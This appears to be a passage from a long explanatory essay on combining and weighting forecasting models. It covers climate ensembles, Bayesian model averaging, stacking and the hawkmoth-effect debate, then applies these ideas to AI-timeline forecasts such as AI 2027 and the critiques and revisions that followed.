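4. They repeat this with each model as the truth.

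In the median test, the weights improved the score for European summer temperature by almost 50 percent. They improved the score for rainfall by about 40 percent in northern Europe but hardly at all for Europe as a whole. In every region, weighting made the projections worse in some tests.

Keeping only the ten best models gave similar median results but was much riskier. For temperature, it worsened the score by more than 75 percent in some of the worst cases. Brunner and colleagues therefore recommend keeping all the models and weighting them when worst cases matter.

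Researchers also have to decide which features of the past climate the models should match. Abramowitz and colleagues describe tests in which choosing models for their accuracy on average temperature improved projections, but choosing them for their accuracy on temperature trends did not. Selecting models for accuracy alone can produce a worse average than selecting them at random when several of the best models are near-copies, because their errors won't cancel.

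Abramowitz and colleagues suggest, as a general-purpose rule, using one model from each institution after removing near-copies that different institutions submitted. An institution could still contribute several models if they were clearly different. This rule doesn't require choosing a statistic, but it will work less well as institutions share more code.

Model-as-truth tests can reject a bad weighting scheme but can't show that a scheme will work on the real climate, because the "truth" in these tests is always another model. If every model leaves out meltwater from Antarctica, every simulated truth leaves it out too, so the weights can pass all the tests and still favour the wrong models. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call such tests necessary but not sufficient.

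Sometimes the models' average is so uncertain that it is better to forecast no change. If the true change is μ and the average has an error variance of V, the expected squared error is V for the average and μ² for a forecast of no change. Forecasting no change is therefore better when μ² is smaller than V, which is more likely if the models' errors are correlated.

Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, applied a statistical test based on this trade-off to 14 models' projections of UK winter rainfall. Assuming a correlation of 0.75, they concluded that forecasters should ignore the average projected change until about 2025. Their claim was that the models couldn't estimate the change well enough to improve the forecast, not that rainfall would stay the same.

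### Bayesian model averaging

Statisticians can also derive weights from Bayes' theorem. In Bayesian model averaging, each model has a prior probability of being true, and its weight is the probability after seeing the data:

P(model k | data) ∝ P(data | model k) × P(model k)

The forecaster then averages the models' probability forecasts using these weights. This is the right procedure if one of the candidates is true and the forecaster doesn't know which. As data accumulate, the true model's weight approaches 1.

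Even when every candidate model is false, the weights usually concentrate on the one that gives the data the highest probability, which may be only slightly less wrong than the others. Suppose the natural log of each observation's probability is, on average, 0.05 higher under model A than under model B. After 20 observations, the odds of A over B have typically risen by a factor of e¹, or about 2.7. After 200, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so if the odds started even, B now has almost no weight.

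Bayesian model averaging can throw away useful information. Suppose daily temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Models A and B both predict the right shape and spread, but A centres the curve 1 degree too low and B centres it just under 1.05 degrees too high. A's log-likelihood is higher by an average of about 0.05 per day. After 200 days, Bayesian model averaging gives A practically all the weight, so the combined forecast is about 1 degree too cold. A plain average of the two central forecasts would be only about 0.02 degrees too warm.

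In *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) applied the method to 37 CMIP6 models to estimate how much the world warms for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit. For each model, they fitted a line relating warming to total emissions in its simulations, then measured how far observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024 departed from that line. The model's weight is proportional to v^(−n/2), where v is the variance of these departures and n is the number of years, here nine.

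The result was 0.58 degrees, with a 90 percent range of 0.37 to 0.79. The IPCC's estimate was 0.45, with a range of 0.27 to 0.63. With the same emissions forecasts, median warming by 2100 is 2.67 degrees under the new estimate and 2.39 under the IPCC's.

The weights were spread across many models, largely because the record is so short. The highest was 0.11, for a NASA GISS model, and seven models had weights close to zero. With nine years of data, a model whose v is 20 percent larger than another's gets 44 percent as much weight. If the same difference persisted for 90 years, it would get about 1/3,700 as much. Having only nine years of data also makes the weights sensitive to chance, including how much natural variability contributed to the record heat of 2023 and 2024.

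Jiang and colleagues tested their method by fitting it to data up to 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 and forecasting the years up to 2024. They also used the weights from recent years to reconstruct warming since 1961. The method did well in both tests, but the first covers at most six years, and the second uses a record that climate modellers already knew when they built their models.

The method doesn't correct for near-copies either. Jiang and colleagues grouped runs under 37 model names but counted two versions of HadGEM3 and the related model ACCESS-CM2 as three separate models. If every model starts with the same prior probability, a model and its exact copy together get twice the weight, relative to the other models, that the original would get alone.

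### Stacking

Stacking avoids the assumption that one model is true by choosing the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate. The forecaster first obtains each model's probability forecast for past outcomes that were not used to fit it, often by leaving out one observation at a time and refitting the model to the rest. Let pₖ(yₜ) be the probability density that model k gave to outcome yₜ. The forecaster then chooses the weights wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that maximize

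Σₜ log[Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yₜ)]

In the temperature example, with enough data, stacking gives about 52 percent of the weight to the cold model and 48 percent to the warm one. On average, the log probability that this mixture assigns to each day's temperature is about 0.36 higher than model A's. Stacking doesn't move all the weight to A as data accumulate, because a forecast that uses both models remains better than A alone. The mixture is centred almost correctly, but its standard deviation is about 1.4 degrees, while the true value is 1 degree.

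Stacking needs many past forecasts of the kind the forecaster wants to make, together with their outcomes. Someone forecasting 50 years ahead would get only three separate tests from 150 years of records. Weights estimated from one-year forecasts may be wrong for 50-year ones, because a process that hardly matters in one year can dominate the outcome after 50 years.

Even with enough data, stacking can only mix the forecasts it is given. If the forecasts are 8, 10 and 12, their weighted average cannot be 20. In the earlier population example, stacking on data up to time 20 would give more weight to the slowest-growing models, but even their forecasts are far too high by time 50.

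## Small errors of structure over long horizons, and the record of past forecasts

Weights based on short forecasts are useful for long ones only if a model that is nearly right now stays nearly right for decades. In a chaotic system, even perfect equations don't guarantee this, because small errors in the starting state grow. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, give the example of weather forecasts, where such errors roughly triple every three days and are about 81 times as large after twelve. This growth is called the butterfly effect, after the title of a 1972 talk by Edward Lorenz.

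Weather forecasters handle uncertainty about the starting state by calculating probabilities from many runs with slightly different starting states. If the equations are right, these probabilities are as good as the measurements allow. A group of researchers around the London School of Economics has argued that errors in the equations are worse, because no set of starting states can correct them. Erica Thompson, one of the group, named this problem the hawkmoth effect, after a relative of the butterfly that is harder to see. Thompson and Smith write in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that you can be "arbitrarily close to the correct equations" and still not get close to the right answer.

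### The demon's apprentices

The best-known argument for the hawkmoth effect is a thought experiment in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014). In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knows the exact state of the world and all its laws, and can therefore calculate the future. Frigg and colleagues give this demon two apprentices with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can measure the starting state only approximately. The Freshman has the same imprecise measurements, and his equations are also slightly wrong.

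They have to forecast the fish in a pond. Let x be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman calculates each week's density from the last with the logistic map:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

The true rule is

next x = (1 − ε)4x(1 − x) + (16ε/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³)

with ε = 0.1. This looks very different but isn't. If y is the Freshman's answer for next week, the true rule simplifies to y − 0.02y(1 − y). The Freshman's error over one week is therefore never more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity. The table follows both rules from a density of exactly 0.3.

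| Week | Freshman's model | True density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The logistic map doubles small differences each week on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to the size of the whole range in about eight weeks. Halving the error in the equation would delay this by only about one week.

Frigg and colleagues then had both apprentices forecast probabilities. They took 1,024 starting densities consistent with the measurements, ran each under both rules, and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal intervals. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The Senior Apprentice's probabilities still reflected the actual fish density, while the Freshman gave high probabilities to densities that did not occur and very low probabilities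 to those that did.

To check that this wasn't bad luck, they repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points. They measured the mismatch after eight weeks by relative entropy,

Σ p_F ln(p_F / p_T)

where p_F and p_T are the Freshman's and the true probabilities for each interval. It is 0 when the two agree completely, and could not exceed about 10.4 in this experiment. The Freshman's probabilities were about right in only a quarter of the cases, and in almost half the relative entropy was 7 or more. Without access to the true rule, the Freshman can't tell the good cases from the bad.

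Forecasts that look good can also be costly. In the next part of the story, the Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead, and pays 1/p pounds for each pound bet on an outcome with forecast probability p. If the Freshman gives an interval a probability of 0.5 percent and the true probability is 5 percent, a £1 bet pays £200 one time in twenty, for an average return of £10. Nine gamblers, who knew no more than the casino, bet by simple rules. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had multiplied their money at least tenfold. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino a million pounds and repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, it usually went bust within a few rounds and never lasted beyond about 40. It survived when the Freshman capped every payout at five times the stake.

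### What the pond has in common with the climate

After 16 and 32 weeks, the two sets of probabilities look similar again because both have spread over the whole range. The Freshman's forecasts are then uninformative but no longer misleading. Some quantities remain easy to forecast, such as the long-run average density, which is 0.5 under the logistic map and about 0.4975 under the true rule. The Freshman can therefore be badly wrong about week 10 and still predict the average over many years to within about half a percent.

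Climate scientists project averages and other statistics under a scenario, not the weather on a particular day in 2080, and these statistics depend much less on the starting state. Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin made this objection to the hawkmoth argument in 2016. Frigg and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They pointed out that two similar equations need not have similar long-run statistics, and that a climate with rising greenhouse gases never settles into a fixed long-run pattern. Both points are correct, but they mean that someone has to study how errors in a climate model affect its averages, because the pond example can't show this.

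### What the stability theorems imply

Frigg and colleagues accepted that one example proves little, and looked for a general result in the mathematics of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every system with sufficiently similar equations behaves in a qualitatively equivalent way. Stated for a map f, every map g close enough to f must have a continuous, reversible relabelling h of the states such that

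h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. The relabelling then turns each path under f into a path under g. Mathematicians have shown that structural stability is typical of smooth flows in two dimensions. In more dimensions it isn't, since Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems can't even be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues concluded that forecasters should assume a non-linear model is unstable until someone shows otherwise. They described the step from instability to bad probability forecasts as plausible but unproved.

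Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker property than chaos. In strong forms of chaos, almost every small change in the starting state grows exponentially into a large difference. A system lacks structural stability if every neighbourhood around it, however small, contains at least one qualitatively different system. This definition doesn't specify how many neighbours are different, how far their forecasts diverge or how long that takes. A structurally unstable model could therefore give excellent forecasts for a thousand years.

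They also object to the pond itself. The definition usually applies to maps that can be run backwards, and the logistic map can't be, because densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. The pond is also difficult to use as an illustration of structural instability because its two rules are qualitatively equivalent by the formula above. Both stretch each half of the range over the whole range, and a suitable relabelling turns one into the other. Their forecasts for particular weeks still diverge, so a proof of qualitative equivalence would not have kept the Freshman's forecasts from going wrong. A forecast can also still be accurate without such a proof.

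Nabergall and colleagues' other main objection concerns what counts as a small error. They prove that one can add a multiple of any function to a map of this kind and, after suitable rescaling, keep the one-step error as small as one likes. Some of these changes will ruin a forecast, while others will hardly affect it. They also prove that infinitely many polynomials with large coefficients stay close to zero between 0 and 1, because their terms nearly cancel. The Freshman's error is of this kind. In their 2017 draft, they ask why anyone should expect a climate modeller to make such a mistake, and doubt that modellers commonly get the order of a polynomial wrong.

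That is a fair question, but nobody has shown that the structural errors in real climate models are more benign than the Freshman's, either. The draft went too far in claiming that "There is no hawkmoth effect" and that small model errors should produce small forecast errors. The later version accepts that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than chaos does, and raises the question of how often this happens.

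In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) argued that the criticisms fail. They restated their claim as a conditional: if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle its ability to produce probabilities good enough to act on. But this limit would matter little in practice if it applied only after ten thousand years, and the theorems don't show when it begins to apply.

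Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that the two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both accept that structural error can be a serious problem in particular cases, and they differ mainly over how widespread it is. Lam defends the relevance of structural stability because a model whose long-run pattern differs qualitatively from the real climate's may be useless for some decisions, even if the difference develops slowly. But Lam warns against concluding from Smale's theorem that most systems are structurally unstable. There is no natural way to measure what share of all possible systems is stable, and the theorem allows whole classes of climate models to be stable, though proving that any realistic model is stable is extremely difficult.

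### Errors that matter without chaos

Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, argues that both sides were asking the wrong question, because chaos is neither sufficient nor necessary for bad forecasts. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can forecast the planets' positions very accurately for centuries, even with slightly wrong equations. Newton's theory misplaces Mercury after a hundred years by only about a fortieth of the apparent width of the Moon. The exponential population models that left out a limit on growth were not chaotic, yet their forecasts ended up 23 times too high.

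Dethier proposes asking whether a conclusion is "safe", meaning that the evidence would support it about as well if the assumptions were replaced with others that are also reasonably likely. A thermometer reading of −5 °C is safer evidence of frost than a reading of −1 °C, because the thermometer could be off by more without changing the conclusion. In the seventeenth century, the shape of a planet's orbit alone was unsafe evidence for the law of gravity. If the orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the force on the planet falls with the square of its distance from the Sun, but if the Sun is at the centre, the force increases in proportion to distance. For a nearly circular orbit, astronomers could barely distinguish the two with the instruments of the time.

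More precise conclusions are more vulnerable to small errors in a model's structure. The prediction that the world will warm this century holds under almost any plausible change to a climate model, but a prediction that summer rainfall in one county will fall by 12 percent may not hold under a new cloud formula. Dethier thinks the hawkmoth argument is best read this way. It may explain why models remain imprecise about small regions, and why more detailed models might not fix this soon. It doesn't give scientists a reason to be less confident in what climate models already do well, since tests of the models are better evidence of how well they perform.

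Frigg and colleagues are right that a small error over one step doesn't guarantee a small one over many, and that running a wrong model from many starting states can produce confident, wrong probabilities. But no theorem extends this to non-linear models in general, as Nabergall and colleagues correctly point out. How long a particular forecast stays good is an empirical question.

### Why a good fit to the past is weak evidence

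The easiest test of a model is whether it reproduces the past, but modellers adjust their models until they do. If, after tuning, a model with sound equations has a 95 percent chance of matching the temperature record and a seriously flawed one has an 85 percent chance, a match raises the probability that a model is sound only from 50 to 53 percent. If the modellers had instead published a forecast before the data existed, the chances might be 70 and 20 percent, and a match would raise the probability from 50 to 78 percent. Even if the data were identical, the match would be stronger evidence in the second case because a flawed model would have been less likely to achieve it.

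Even when a model matches the record without being tuned to it, the match tests the model only under the conditions in the record. Suppose warming in degrees is really 0.45F + 0.02F², where F is the extra heating in watts per square metre, because some feedback strengthens as the world warms. A modeller who leaves out the feedback uses 0.5F. As F rises from 0 to 3, the two formulas never differ by more than about 0.03 degrees, far too little to notice in yearly temperatures. At 6 watts, the model gives 3.0 degrees, but the actual warming is 3.42. Doubling the heating from 3 to 6 watts makes the error fourteen times as large, even though neither formula is chaotic.

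Forecasts made before the events are much better evidence than reconstructions of the past, and some climate forecasts are now half a century old.

### Climate projections old enough to check

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, from 14 models published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming observed after each projection was published. Ten were consistent with the observations.

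To avoid blaming the models for wrong guesses about emissions, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of extra heating, which they converted into an implied transient climate response:

implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the increase in heating over the same period, and F₂ₓ is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.3 degrees of warming per decade because its makers expected heating to grow by 0.6 watts per square metre, and the world then warmed by 0.2 degrees while heating grew by 0.4. The projected warming was 50 percent too high, but the projection and the observations both imply a response of 1.85 degrees to doubled carbon dioxide, so the model's physics is consistent with what happened. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

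The best-known projection, which James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988, overestimated the rate of warming by roughly 50 percent in its middle scenario. Much of the excess came from assuming too much growth in methane and in the refrigerant gases that governments had only just begun to restrict. Adjusting for those assumptions is a fair way to judge the model, but a planner in 1988 would have faced the whole error, including the part due to emissions. The adjustment also relies on estimates of the actual heating, which are uncertain mainly because of aerosols.

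These results are impressive for the early models. In 1970 the global temperature had not risen for about three decades, so a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have predicted no warming. The results are less impressive for projections from the 2000s, when extending the trend would have worked quite well. The 17 successes are also not 17 independent tests, because the projections cover overlapping years on one planet. And an error that grows with warming, like the missing feedback above, would barely have shown yet.

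In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes applied similar methods to projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the measure, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, and their average warming of 0.20 degrees per decade was about the same as in academic and government projections. Their accuracy adds little independent evidence about the physics, because the company's scientists drew on the same theory as the others and all the projections were judged against the same observed warming. Newer models have not always done better, since the average CMIP6 model has warmed too fast.

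### Global averages and regional patterns

Other quantities have a more mixed record. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues reported in 2025 that the IPCC's middle projection of sea-level rise from the mid-1990s was nearly 8 centimetres over 30 years, close to the 9 centimetres that followed. But the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so part of the match came from other errors that offset this one. If the same projection were extended to 2100, the errors might not keep cancelling, since ice sheets may contribute a growing share of the rise.

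Some broad patterns in past projections have held up well. In 2017, Ronald Stouffer and Syukuro Manabe checked a projection they had published with a colleague in 1989. In their model, the land warmed more than the sea, the far north warmed most, and the ocean around Antarctica warmed little. Observations showed the same large-scale pattern. Yet much newer models got the Pacific trend wrong.

A global average is easier to forecast partly because many errors cancel in it. If a model's currents carry too much heat into one ocean and too little into another, one region may be a degree too warm and another a degree too cold while the global figure is right. If 25 equally large regions each have an independent error of typically 1 degree, their average is typically off by only 0.2 degrees. Chance swings in temperature also cancel, so a trend stands out sooner in the global average than in a single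 region. An error in how clouds everywhere respond to warming would not cancel.

The global temperature also depends on fairly simple physics. The Earth gains heat when it absorbs more energy than it sends back to space, and moving heat between regions doesn't directly change the total. Regional rainfall, by contrast, depends on where winds and storm tracks go, and small changes in a model can shift them by hundreds of kilometres.

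The hawkmoth warning deserves most attention when projections are local and detailed. Frigg and colleagues aimed it partly at UKCP09, a set of British climate projections from 2009 that gave probabilities for quantities such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. UKCP09 also supplied daily weather series for future 30-year periods on a grid of 5-kilometre squares. The good record of global projections gives a London planner some reason to expect hotter summers, but very little reason to trust a probability for one day's temperature in one city 70 years ahead.

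## Models of AI progress that share an assumption

Forecasters trying to predict when AI will reach a given ability have far less to go on than climate scientists. They have a handful of models, a few years of data and no agreed theory of what produces such abilities. A typical model uses trends in computing power, AI software efficiency and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Most of these inputs are uncertain, so the forecaster chooses a range for each, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and calculates a date. The result is a probability distribution over dates, which might give, for example, a 50 percent chance that AI reaches the ability by 2030.

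Many of these models rely on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. If an AI completes 80 percent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, its 80 percent time horizon is 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about that length. Time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

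### The two methods behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". With 5 percent of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies of this AI for each of its research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

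The first method extends the trend in time horizons. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles about every 4.5 months, and runs until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years and Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months. Each gave a 40 to 50 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant (exponential growth) and about the same chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before (superexponential growth).

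The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. It then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were 18 for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects, 1.7 for specialist skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. Both methods shorten the wait because AI is expected to speed up AI research along the way.

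| Median date (80 percent range) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |

### How much their agreement could add

The two methods agree closely, but they have a lot in common. Lifland's largest gap, the 18 months for longer tasks, comes from the same time-horizon calculation as the first method, including the chance of superexponential growth. Both methods also use the same calculation of how much AI speeds up research. Without that speed-up, Lifland's median under the second method would have been four years later.

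Other results suggest that the agreement came mainly from these shared inputs. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the second method with their own estimates and got a median of 2032. Changing the forecasters therefore moved the median by four or five years, compared with a year at most for changing the method. When Lifland revised both methods in May 2025 in response to feedback, both medians rose by two years, from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030.

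The agreement still showed that the early date didn't depend on the 10-year horizon required by Lifland's first method, since the second requires only about a month. But it couldn't test the growth curve or the research speed-up. If the two methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the methods would be equivalent to 1.1 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of models.

### titotal's critique

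In June 2025 a computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the forecast's text and code. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, then n doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Calculating how long it takes to reach a horizon of 10 working years shows that the starting point hardly matters.

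| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that could do practically nothing would therefore reach the goal only eight months later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successors. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but found little reason to choose it. The recent speed-up in the trend rested on few data points and might be temporary. Lifland and Jurkovic had also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two, but gave no measurements. A further argument, that companies now release models sooner after training them, supported the opposite conclusion, because if older models had waited longer for release, true progress between models was slower than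 it appears from the release dates. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

Even the "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially once the research speed-up was added. titotal ran that speed-up backwards in time and found that it implied AI progress was about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

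Some of the text was also misleading about the code. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fit. A widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted time horizons also didn't come from the model.

titotal's most general objection was that the data allow too many curves. Two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and read off when they would reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds.

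| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20 percent shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

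titotal endorsed none of these curves and offered no dates of their own. Their advice was to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

### The authors' reply

Lifland and some of his AI 2027 co-authors replied in detail in late 2025. They rejected most of the criticisms but accepted several, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the problems the two had found, and a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

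About nine months of that shift came from one bug in the research speed-up. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant progress to be 1.87 times as fast halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. With the bug fixed, the speed-up no longer contradicted their estimates for earlier years. The superexponential curve also fitted past time horizons better, though the exponential one fitted worse. Lifland and Jurkovic admitted that the better fit was partly luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing.

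They defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. METR measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If building such an AI takes a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. They agreed with titotal that the recent data were weak evidence either way.

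They replied to the 15-nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. By their formula, its first doubling would take about 16 years instead of 4.5 months. This answers the objection but doesn't justify the 10 percent figure. The argument from infinite horizons doesn't justify it either, because it implies that a faster rise eventually happens but not when it starts. Lifland himself guessed that the faster rise would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, and that the model's curve rose too quickly before then.

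The authors conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point, that the graph should have come from the model, and that many curves fit the data. But they noted that the graph had shown longer horizons for 2025 than the model did, so judging new results against it had understated their case.

Their broader defence was that people can't avoid relying on some forecast, since even someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about AI, if only that it won't matter. They thought a flawed model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone, and that publishing models lets other people find the mistakes. titotal's critique supports the point about publishing, because it improved the forecast. That doesn't mean a reader in April 2025 should have put much trust in a median that was about to move by more than two years.

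### The December 2025 model

The successor, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), replaced both methods. It still starts from METR's trend, but ties time horizons to effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of software. It models how fast these inputs grow, how much AI automates coding, and how good AI's "research taste" becomes, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

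The first of the old methods gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's central estimates and superexponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller research speed-up before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model didn't account for improvements getting harder to find. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments each added about a year. The AI Futures Project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Lifland also moved the model's overall median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Like the allowance for discrepancy in climate projections, this adjustment rested on judgement because the model's output couldn't provide it.

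The disputed growth curve still affected the forecasts. Switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed another member's date for fully automated coding by five years, to 2034. The forecasters later moved their dates earlier again. AI Productivity (2026) reports that in early 2026 Lifland's median for fully automated coding moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because the team had switched to a newer version of METR's benchmark.

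### Models with other foundations

Some forecasters start from the human brain instead. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the brain, then projected when developers would have it. Her median estimate was 2050. Tom Davidson's later model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, kept this approach but added AI speeding up its own development. They gave 2040 and 2034. With newer data on computing power and software, Davidson's model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because both later models build on Cotra's approach, the three are closer to one source of evidence than to three separate ones.

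METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, is a better test of the AI Futures Model because it leaves out time horizons and superexponential growth altogether. It has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its central equation is

S′ = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ its rate of growth, L the number of human researchers, C computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so their labour counts double. If it does 99 percent, their labour counts a hundredfold. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β how quickly further improvements get harder. As C × S grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 but never reaches it.

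The median date for 99 percent automation was still 2032, so a model can forecast a date in the early 2030s without the curve that titotal criticized. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the parameter governing that curve could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. But Kwa took the parameter ranges partly from other AI forecasting models and from asking around, so the two models may share errors in their inputs.

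All these models assume that computing power and software will keep improving for long enough, and that these improvements will keep producing more capable AI. None includes an ability that current methods can't reach at any scale. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". The models' agreement can't show how likely a wall or a deliberate slowdown is, because they all leave out both. A simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue also assumes that nothing stops the growth. It starts at about $20 billion, multiplies by 4.1 each year, and reaches $100 trillion at the end of 2031.

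### How the forecasts have fared

So far, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

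| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
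| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40 percent against an actual 40.7), but too low by about 13 points on a test of computer use and by 20 on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

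Averaging forecasts doesn't help much when separate groups miss in the same direction. Todd's forecast of 32 percent for FrontierMath was already higher than most, so an average would have been even further from the actual 94 percent. Todd attributes part of the error to a question every forecaster faced in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. The misses on mathematics, coding and time horizons are therefore closer to one error about the pace of progress than to several independent errors.

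AI 2027 did better than most. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. On some measures they have moved faster. For example, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year at that point.

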